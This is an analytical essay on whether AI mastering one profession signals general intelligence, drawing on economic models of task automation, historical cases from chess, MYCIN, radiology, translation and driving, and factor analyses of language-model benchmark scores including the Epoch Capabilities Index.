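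But firms also have a reason to automate the whole job. In an example from the essay in Imas's newsletter, automating a task costs $10 million. For that money, the firm gets a somewhat more productive worker if the job has 19 other human tasks left, but saves the whole wage if it has none. A commenter on the essay infers that firms will invest little in automating such jobs until one human task remains, and then replace the worker almost overnight. White-collar workers would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value. Whether a firm keeps the worker or automates the whole job depends on wages, the cost of the technology and how much quality customers will give up for a lower price.

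### Sudden changes from gradual progress

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show another way for smooth progress to produce sudden automation. They model production as a sequence of steps and let a firm join neighbouring steps into an AI "chain", in which a person checks only the final output. Suppose three consecutive steps take an hour each by hand, and checking AI's work takes half an hour, whether it covers one step or all three. When AI gets something wrong, it tries again and the worker checks again. If AI gets each step right half the time, checking the steps one at a time takes three hours on average, which saves no time. At 65%, the fastest method is to let AI run all three steps and check the end result, which takes about an hour and 50 minutes, falling to about 41 minutes at 90%. So as AI's reliability rises from 50% to 65%, the firm switches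 from doing every step by hand to having AI do all three.

Demirer and colleagues have some evidence for this. They combined O*NET's tasks with records of how people use Anthropic's models and found that the steps done by AI are next to each other more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, AI was also more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it did. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model supply it for that part of the analysis, but the clustering also appears in business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves. The findings are about steps within a workflow and don't show that whole professions cluster, but they do mean that a sudden rise in AI use across several professions would be weak evidence of a new general ability.

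Firms can also change which tasks make up a job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), Gans considers a radiologist who both reads images and consults with physicians. If AI starts to read the images, the hospital might have the radiologist monitor the AI as well as consult, or it might hire a specialist to monitor the AI and leave the radiologist with only consultation. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to split tasks off from the rest of the job.

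Whether work can be split between people and machines depends partly on whether they can combine partial solutions. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models problems that need two kinds of knowledge. In a tax dispute, for example, AI might know the law but misread the client, while a person understands the client but not the law. If they can pool what they know, they can solve the problem together, and the firm doesn't need a machine with both abilities. If each can offer only a complete solution, neither can help. Where pooling works, a profession can lose most of its work to AI without AI mastering it, and there may be no clear date when the profession is automated.

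### Work the economy can grow without

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses "bottleneck" in a different sense, for the whole economy rather than one job. Bottleneck work must expand, or else become infinitely valuable, if output is to grow without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, advancing science and feeding people. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. He suggests literature, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

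Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives, meaning that computers can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He proves that the economy then eventually automates all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work. If people alone did some bottleneck work, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and growth would stall. Growth can continue without more supplementary work, so the economy automates that work only if the computing power costs less than the people. If replicating an hour of a judge's work cost $300 in computing power, nobody would pay a judge more than $300 an hour, but a judge willing to work for $200 would keep the job.

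So people may keep working in a profession long after AI can do it, which makes their continued employment weak evidence against the joint-arrival claim. Restrepo's model can't support the claim either, because each kind of work in it has its own date at which automation becomes possible, with no limit on how far apart those dates are.

### Good on average, bad at work

An AI system may also do well on average and still fail in a particular workplace. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares such a system to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it has mastered. Between pylons the system has to guess, and the planks sag more over longer gaps. If the gaps alternate between two metres and eight, they average five metres. But someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average gap they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can't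 see the pylons and can tolerate an average gap of at most six metres should stay off the bridge, even though the five-metre average looks safe.

The full model puts tasks along a line, with known answers at random points. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap of average length 2/λ, because long gaps contain more tasks. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It's less clear that the paradox applies to real benchmarks, which usually sample tasks rather than gaps.

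In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans relies on a simpler mechanism that clearly applies. The mix of tasks in a benchmark differs from the mix in each workplace. Suppose AI fails on 5% of legal research tasks and 35% of client interviews. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would show a 20% failure rate. The rate would be 29% for a legal aid office that spends 80% of its time on interviews and 8% for a research department that spends 10% on them. Gans recommends that AI companies report scores by category so that buyers can weight them to match their own work.

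The bridge model also helps estimate when AI could automate different professions. Doubling the number of pylons halves every gap, so the system improves everywhere but stays just as uneven. Suppose auditing and litigation have the same tolerance for error, but litigation's gaps are four times as long. Once AI is good enough for auditing, its coverage has to double twice more before it is good enough for litigation. That takes two years if coverage doubles every year, or ten if it doubles every five years.

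The gap would matter less if users knew which tasks AI could do reliably. They could then use AI for those tasks and do the rest themselves, much as a firm could automate ordinary cases if its system recognised the unusual ones.

### Which facts would settle it

Models like these can show that a pattern is possible and what would produce it, but which pattern holds depends on assumptions that economists have to supply. For example, Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains in growth have to wait until AI takes over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026) base their version of the argument, in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, on how past automation affected growth in the United States. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the disagreement probably depends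 on how general-purpose AI will be. If AI will be much more general than earlier machines, data about those machines are a poor guide to AI's effect on growth.

The most useful evidence would be a record of why AI fails in each profession. If agents fail at law, accounting and engineering because they forget what they learned last week, one improvement could make it possible to automate all three. One improvement probably won't be enough if they fail at law because they misread clients and at engineering because they misread drawings. After developers fix a weakness, researchers can also check whether results improve across many professions or in just one.

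Another test is to compare the share of tasks AI can do with the share of whole jobs it can do. If each job consists of 20 independent tasks, AI that can do 90% of tasks should be able to do about one job in eight. If it can't do any, the jobs probably all require some ability it lacks. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What can machines learn, and what does it mean for occupations*, rated 18,156 O*NET tasks for their suitability for machine learning and found that most occupations had some suitable tasks but few were fully automatable. Independent tasks and a shared bottleneck would both produce that result when AI can do only a small share of tasks, so the test becomes informative only as that share approaches 100%. Researchers would also need to measure how quickly AI is learning the remaining tasks, since that determines whether, under the independent-task model, jobs become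 automatable within five years of each other or over several decades.

In a December 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel noted that AI companies were paying for training exercises to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were soon going to learn on the job. That inference is a little too strong, because a company might buy Excel training that earns money this year even if it expected its models to learn on the job the next. But if companies stopped buying such training while their models kept getting better at new kinds of work, that would be a good sign that the companies had found an ability that carries over between tasks.

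## Chess, diagnosis, translation and driving: past predictions against outcomes

For seventy years, researchers have predicted which tasks a machine would need general intelligence to do. Machines now do several of those tasks well, so we can check whether the systems that succeeded were general and what happened to the people who did the work before.

### Chess

In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI research, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. The reason, according to a history of the period quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), was that the first AI researchers thought a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. They hoped to isolate these principles in chess, as easily as anywhere else, and then apply them to other work. In 1957, Simon had forecast that a computer would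 be world chess champion within ten years.

By the mid-1970s, the best chess programs played like good amateurs. Douglas Hofstadter, who was then writing *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessed in the book that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would be generally intelligent, and might tell its opponent that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He believed this because Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had persuaded him that experts win by recognising the kind of position they face and the plan it calls for, whereas programs search through possible moves. Hearst argued that programs would never reach the top without this ability to see abstract patterns.

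Hearst was right about how people play, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves. It examined around 200 million positions a second, scored the positions at the end of each line of play, and picked the move that left it best off against the strongest replies. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* describes how little else an earlier version could do. It could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or what checkmate is.

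Writing after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996, Davis defended Hofstadter's deeper point. He argued that Kasparov had won because he could step outside the game, see the machine's weaknesses and exploit them. The rematch showed that enough computing speed could beat a person with that ability, at least within chess. Davis had allowed for this, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would remain far more adaptable than one who can't. That still seems true, but it concerns what makes a mind general, while Hofstadter's prediction was about what it takes to win at chess.

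Hofstadter conceded in stages that he had been wrong about chess. During the 1996 match he remarked, "I used to think chess required thought", but he still believed that some achievements, including music and literature, required a humanlike mind. In 2014 he told a group of Google researchers that his prediction about chess had been "dead wrong".

Simon was wrong about the date by thirty years. He and his colleagues were also wrong to expect that a champion chess program would reveal principles they could use elsewhere, since Deep Blue's methods were of little use beyond similar games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. This method was much more general than Deep Blue's, but DeepMind still had to train a separate network for each game.

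### MYCIN

Researchers built an expert-level medical program two decades before Deep Blue's victory. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on which drugs to give for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It used if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge. The program started from possible conclusions and prompted the doctor for evidence that would support each one.

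*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a blind test of the program. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that supplied MYCIN's input. MYCIN's advice and the treatment each patient had received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that a computer had written some.

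| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
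| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, which is too small a lead to mean anything with only ten cases, but the test is good evidence that it chose drugs about as well as specialists did. Five of the seven missed infections in the study came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis, where one subtle clue was a headache that had lasted a week. MYCIN did not miss the infection. Yu and colleagues point out that doctors have to think of a disease to recognise it, whereas a rare disease stayed in MYCIN's rules once someone had added it.

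This complicates the argument that rare cases require general intelligence. A narrow machine can be better than people at rare cases that someone has listed, but it can fail on the others. McCarthy (1984), in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE*, gives the example of telling MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines. The program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, which would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration long before the course ended. MYCIN had no concept of death, doctors or hospitals. If a user named a bacterium discovered after the program was completed, it returned "unrecognized response".

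McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, as long as its user had some. That makes it a counterexample to the claim that expert-level prescribing needs general intelligence, but only weak evidence against the same claim about medicine as a whole. A doctor still had to examine the patient, decide what to record and notice when the advice was absurd. MYCIN's builders planned to try it on hospital wards but never did. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, they retired its infectious-disease knowledge in 1978 despite its strong results.

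Other narrow systems of the period did go into use. Muehlhauser cites R1, a program that configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. A computer order contains nearly all the information such a program needs, which isn't the case when diagnosing a patient. Muehlhauser also found that the excitement about AI in the early 1980s was mostly about selling such narrow systems. By then, few experts were discussing human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, so they don't seem to have treated expert performance in one field as a sign of it.

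### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice about training, which also depended on things outside Hinton's expertise.

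The advice was bad. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the number at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025 and struggled to fill their vacancies.

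Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis. Even that narrower prediction has only partly come true. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa counts over 700 radiology models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, but most detect a single finding in one type of image. About 60% of the models cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals whose data the developers didn't use. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

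Breast screening is the most thoroughly studied use of diagnostic software, and its history shows that good results in trials may not carry over to clinics. In the 1990s, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms helped radiologists in trials. American regulators approved it in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74% of mammograms. But when researchers followed seven clinics that had adopted it, they found that the clinics did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancers. The software may have made radiologists less accurate. In one experiment, specialists using it caught barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without it caught 68%. Many apparently assumed that a film without marks showed no cancer.

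Today's software does better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

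Those percentages need careful interpretation because the denominator is the number of cancers found either at screening or in the roughly two years afterwards. The trial's figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. But only 11 fewer women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings (82 against 93), a difference that chance could explain. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have been found within two years otherwise. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught early, and others may never have done any harm.

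The trial also compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show whether AI reads mammograms better than people. ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to testing that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review, reports that AI alone led to the detection of about 98% as many cancers in that study as standard reading by two radiologists, which was close enough to count as no worse. Hinton was therefore roughly right about this one type of image, and a system that can only read mammograms was good enough.

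Narrow systems can sometimes also detect cases outside their limits. Mousa describes IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and is one of the few systems allowed to do this without a doctor reading the image. It accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the condition, and if glare or poor focus spoils a picture, it stops and refers the patient to a specialist. Unlike MYCIN with its cholera patient, it avoids many of the cases it can't handle, using simple checks on the patient and the photograph. These checks work because its designers knew most of what could go wrong with a photograph of an eye. A law firm can't write a similar list of what could go wrong for its clients.

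One reason there are more radiologists than before is that they do a lot besides reading scans. A 2012 study that Mousa cites found that staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Their other work included supervising examinations, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors. If AI cut all their reading time by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, it would save about 16% of their working time. American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If the rest of their work grew in proportion, hospitals would still need about 5% more of their time than before (0.84 × 1.25 = 1.05).

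A commenter on Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing except read images. If other duties protected the profession, these radiologists should have been replaced first. The commenter thinks rules protect radiologists more than their other duties do, and there is a good case for this in the United States. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician performs the final read. Many malpractice insurers also refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. A hospital would therefore gain little from replacing a remote reader, even if the software were just as good.

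This affects how much we can infer about other professions from radiology. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. If they had disappeared, other jobs might still have been safe, because reading images suits AI unusually well. But radiologists are thriving, which he takes as some reassurance for everyone else. That reassurance is weaker because payment rules and insurance might have kept radiologists in work even if AI could do the whole job, and copywriters have neither protection. Radiology's strong job market is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do, and not much better as evidence about less regulated work.

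### Translation

The argument that translation needs general intelligence is older than most AI research. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of the sentence "The box was in the pen," said of a child who has found his missing toy box. To see that "pen" means a playpen, a translator has to know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that a machine would need an encyclopaedia's worth of knowledge about the world to translate well, and he thought the idea of giving a machine that knowledge was absurd. Six years later, an official committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none would soon. The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation, as Muehlhauser notes.

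For about half a century, the pessimists seemed to be right about translation quality. Then in 2016 Google switched its translation service to neural networks trained on enormous numbers of sentences paired with their translations. These networks could only translate, but they did it well enough for product listings, manuals and much everyday reading. General-purpose language models have since overtaken such systems. They came first in most language pairs at the field's main annual competition in 2024, though the organisers titled their report *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*.

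This history gives both sides some support. A narrow system took over much of the ordinary work without anyone writing an encyclopaedia for it, which suggests that cheap, adequate translation didn't need general knowledge. But general knowledge does seem to help with very good translation, since the best translations now come from models that have absorbed something like the encyclopaedia Bar-Hillel had in mind. He would have expected that result if he had thought such an encyclopaedia possible.

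Translators have fared worse than radiologists. Many now correct machine drafts, usually for less per word than translating from scratch pays. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions that used Google Translate more and less. They estimated that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, over a third of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares could be lower.

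Most translators need no licence, working on the text is most of the job, and many customers will accept a mediocre translation if it costs almost nothing. These conditions probably explain the difference between the two professions better than how much intelligence each requires. Courts, publishers and drug companies still pay people to translate or check texts in which an error could have serious consequences.

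### Driving

Predictions about driving have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that a left turn across oncoming traffic takes so much perception and judgment that it was hard to imagine writing rules for it. In 2010, Google revealed that its cars were driving themselves on Californian roads. Levy and Murnane may have been right that nobody could write the rules, but engineers could train much of the system on examples. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla didn't start a taxi service until June 2025, and then only with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each passenger seat.

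Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2025 the service also covered parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and Baidu was running driverless taxis in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. These systems are narrow, since they only drive, and only within areas that their operators have chosen and usually mapped in detail.

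Driverless cars also get help from people. When the situation is unclear, for example at a road closure, a Waymo car can request advice from a remote worker, who doesn't steer it. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 such workers were on duty at any one time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Cruise, a rival that has since closed its taxi service, needed far more help. In 2023 *The New York Times* reported that its staff were intervening every two and a half to five miles.

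This is close to Eric Drexler's suggestion that a narrow system could ask people for advice, and it works well enough in driving to sell. A car that can't handle a situation can usually slow down or stop while it waits for advice, which a lawyer can rarely do in the middle of a cross-examination. Engineers took far longer to automate driving, which most teenagers can learn in a few months, than to build a program that could beat the world chess champion. This fits Hans Moravec's argument that skills people find easy can be harder to automate than skills they find difficult.

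### From tasks to professions

For well-defined tasks, this record refutes the necessity claim. Chess, choosing drugs for meningitis and reading mammograms all take people years to master, and in each case a machine with no other abilities reached expert level. Some of the best-informed researchers of their time had expected otherwise. However, famous mistakes are a biased sample of predictions, and some were more reasonable than their reputation suggests. In 1960, Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but Muehlhauser points out that Simon also discussed the jobs in which people would keep their advantage.

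The signal claim also does poorly, though only two cases, chess and MYCIN, are old enough for a fair test. General AI did not arrive within twenty years of either. Neural translation, driverless taxis and good automated mammogram readers all appeared within the last ten years or so, just as language models were becoming general. Someone who took any of them as a sign that general AI was coming might look fairly prescient today, although the systems were narrow.

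Those three successes came close together because all of them relied on deep neural networks, which better chips and larger datasets made practical in the 2010s. That gives the joint-arrival claim some support, at least for tasks, even though each system could do only one task. Chess came much earlier because search was enough for it.

Defenders of the necessity claim can correctly reply that none of these cases was about a profession. Choosing an antibiotic is one part of practising medicine, and reading scans is one part of radiology. The record is therefore much weaker evidence about whole jobs. No machine in these cases has fully taken over a demanding profession. Taxi driving comes closest to a whole job, but most people wouldn't call it an expert profession. However, a profession's survival doesn't show that machines can't do the work. Chess grandmasters still earn prize money decades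 after Deep Blue because audiences want to watch people play.

If chess, diagnosis and translation don't count as counterexamples, people who think mastering a profession requires general intelligence still have to say which part of the work requires it. In radiology, candidates include noticing that a scan is strange in a way no dataset covers and working out what a colleague really needs to know. Narrow systems have not yet mastered either, and developers may never try to build ones that could, since they now use general models for most new work, including software engineering.

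## How abilities correlate across AI models

Developers now use one general model for most kinds of work, which raises the question of whether the models that are best at one kind are also best at the others. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. He attributed this to a single underlying ability, which he called g, for general intelligence. Researchers now apply the methods that grew out of his work to AI models' benchmark scores.

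### One number for many tests

Suppose 50 models each take 12 tests. A researcher converts every score into standard deviations from that test's average, then finds the weighted average of the 12 results that best reproduces the differences between the models, called the first principal component. This component would account for all the variation if one number could predict every model's score on every test, and for slightly more than a twelfth, by chance, if the tests had nothing in common. Factor analysis is a similar method that separates out whatever is specific to each test, such as badly worded questions, and uses only what the tests share.

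In the simplest case, where every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the component's share of the variation is

share = r + (1 − r)/K.

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 54%, which is within the usual human range of 40% to 60% given in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The second term matters when there are few tests, since even two unrelated tests give a share of 50%.

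A large share doesn't explain why abilities go together. Spearman suspected that a kind of mental energy was behind all of them. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested instead that each test draws on many small, separate processes, and that scores correlate because tests share some of these processes. In AI models, abilities may also correlate for other reasons. Krakauer points out that most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers work to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

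### How large the common factor is

Early results conflicted. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word), while *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of tests and models. The two findings are also partly compatible, because the three factors were correlated. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews this work, comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so models with higher comprehension tended to be better at the other two.

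Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" was a better description of their findings than "intelligence", because their general factor looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. François Chollet makes much the same distinction between skill and intelligence.

More recent studies mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variation than those found in random data of the same size. Both found only one such factor. In *One Capability or Many?*, the first component explained about 79% of the variation across 12 tests, while in random data it would rarely explain more than 15%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports a smaller share across a wider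 collection of benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation due to one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2023 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, March 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, April 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *One Capability or Many?*, August 2026 | frontier models | 12 | 79% |

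The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some come from factor analysis and some from principal component analysis. Most are still higher than the human figure. They are evidence against the chess pattern, because a language model that is unusually good at one benchmark is usually good at the others too.

### Old models and new ones

Part of the general factor's size comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size would correlate strongly with spelling ability, because older children have bigger feet and more schooling. Among children of the same age, the correlation would nearly vanish. Similarly, a model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at almost everything, so any data set that includes both will show a large general factor.

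Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across its benchmarks. The correlation was only a little lower between fields (0.68) than within a field (0.79). Squaring 0.68 gives 0.46, so a model's rank in mathematics would typically account for a bit under half of the variation in its rank in coding. It would probably account for less among models released in the same month.

Krakauer tried to avoid the problem by comparing models only with others from the same period. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers had started to train models to reason at length before answering, it explained 64%. Krakauer sees the lower share as a sign of specialisation, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. Four models can produce at most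 three components, so the largest would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. The 79% share among frontier models in August 2026 suggests that any specialisation has been limited.

The range of tests probably matters more. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) estimates the "effective dimensionality" of benchmark scores, which is roughly the number of equally important, independent abilities that would produce the same spread. It found about seven for 49 frontier models on 31 benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, writing, images and work by agents. By the usual formula, the largest component then accounts for at most 37% of the variation, less than half the share that *One Capability or Many?* found with 12 benchmarks. Professional work is more varied than any of these collections, so the common factor across all professions is probably weaker than the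 headline percentages suggest.

### What is left over

After removing the main factor, Epoch AI also found a second component, barely larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, and relatively poor at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The analyst couldn't identify this pattern until a colleague recognized it as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's.

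Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could explain the main factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to raise each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claude's unusual profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. It considers the money developers spend on specialised training data to be stronger evidence.

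That evidence is fairly weak. The second component might be noise, and many scores were missing and had to be estimated from those of similar models. Claude's weakness in mathematics may also be fading. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the shortfall was within one point on Epoch's index for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A general improvement might have raised Claude's mathematical ability, or Anthropic might have paid for better mathematical training. Training experiments can distinguish between these explanations, but scores can't.

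For the joint-arrival claim, the two worlds differ most in professions that developers neglect. If AI progress is deep, a model should get better at pharmacy or surveying even if nobody trains it for them. If progress is contingent, models will improve at those professions only after someone decides the training data is worth buying. Software engineering and law could then be automated at about the same time only because both markets are large, with smaller professions following much later.

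### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that one number can summarise a model, and uses it to compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

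A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 2, a model one unit better should score 88% and a model one unit worse 12%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the observed scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, but the method works as long as the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap. If an old model and a middling one were both scored on an easy benchmark, and the middling model and a new one were both scored on a hard benchmark, all three can be placed on the same scale.

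Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully capture a model's abilities, but on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. To score models in a particular field, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties and steepnesses from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone.

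In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's two fields amounts to about five months of progress. Fable's three-point lead over Astra in software engineering amounts to less than three months, and could be partly noise, because the 90% intervals around Epoch's scores are often several points wide.

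The scores also change after publication, because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together and recalculates as results come in. By 23 October, Claude Fable 5.1's score had changed from 164 to 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record general score of 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) reported without a breakdown by field. Lee's figures therefore describe the leading models of early autumn and aren't directly comparable with later scores.

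The index compares models with each other, so Astra's scores don't show that AI is about equally good at mathematics and software engineering. A mathematics score of 170 means only that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general score of 170. If every model were far better than any human mathematician and worse than a trainee programmer, a typical model would still get the same score in both fields.

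The breakdown also can't show whether the fields are improving at the same speed, since Epoch scales all of them to rise at the pace of the general index. A field with few benchmarks hardly affects the general score. To build a cybersecurity index, Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks, because its general pool contained almost none. The general index is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't measure how close any of them is to doing a job. Hong found that the two models at the top of it in November still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

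### In step but years apart

All the correlation studies have the same gap in their evidence. The table below gives invented scores for one model from each year on three parts of a lawyer's work. A score of zero is the level of a competent professional, and each point is an equal step in ability.

| Year | Legal research | Client interviews | Running a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −1 | −5 | −5.00 |
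| 2024 | 0 | −4 | −4.75 |
| 2025 | 1 | −3 | −4.50 |
| 2026 | 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| Reaches zero, if the trend holds | 2024 | 2028 | 2043 |

Every pair of columns has a correlation of exactly 1, and a single factor explains 100% of the variation. Yet AI reaches professional level in legal research four years earlier than in client interviews and 19 years earlier than in running a case. The correlation doesn't reflect these gaps because the calculation first subtracts each test's average, which removes information about how far a skill is from professional level, and divides by the test's spread, which removes information about how fast the skill is improving.

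The common factor is therefore good evidence that new models improve at many things together, but it tells us almost nothing about whether they will reach professional level in different fields at around the same time. That would follow for law and accounting if AI were equally far below professional level in both and improving equally fast, but factor analysis doesn't show whether either condition holds.

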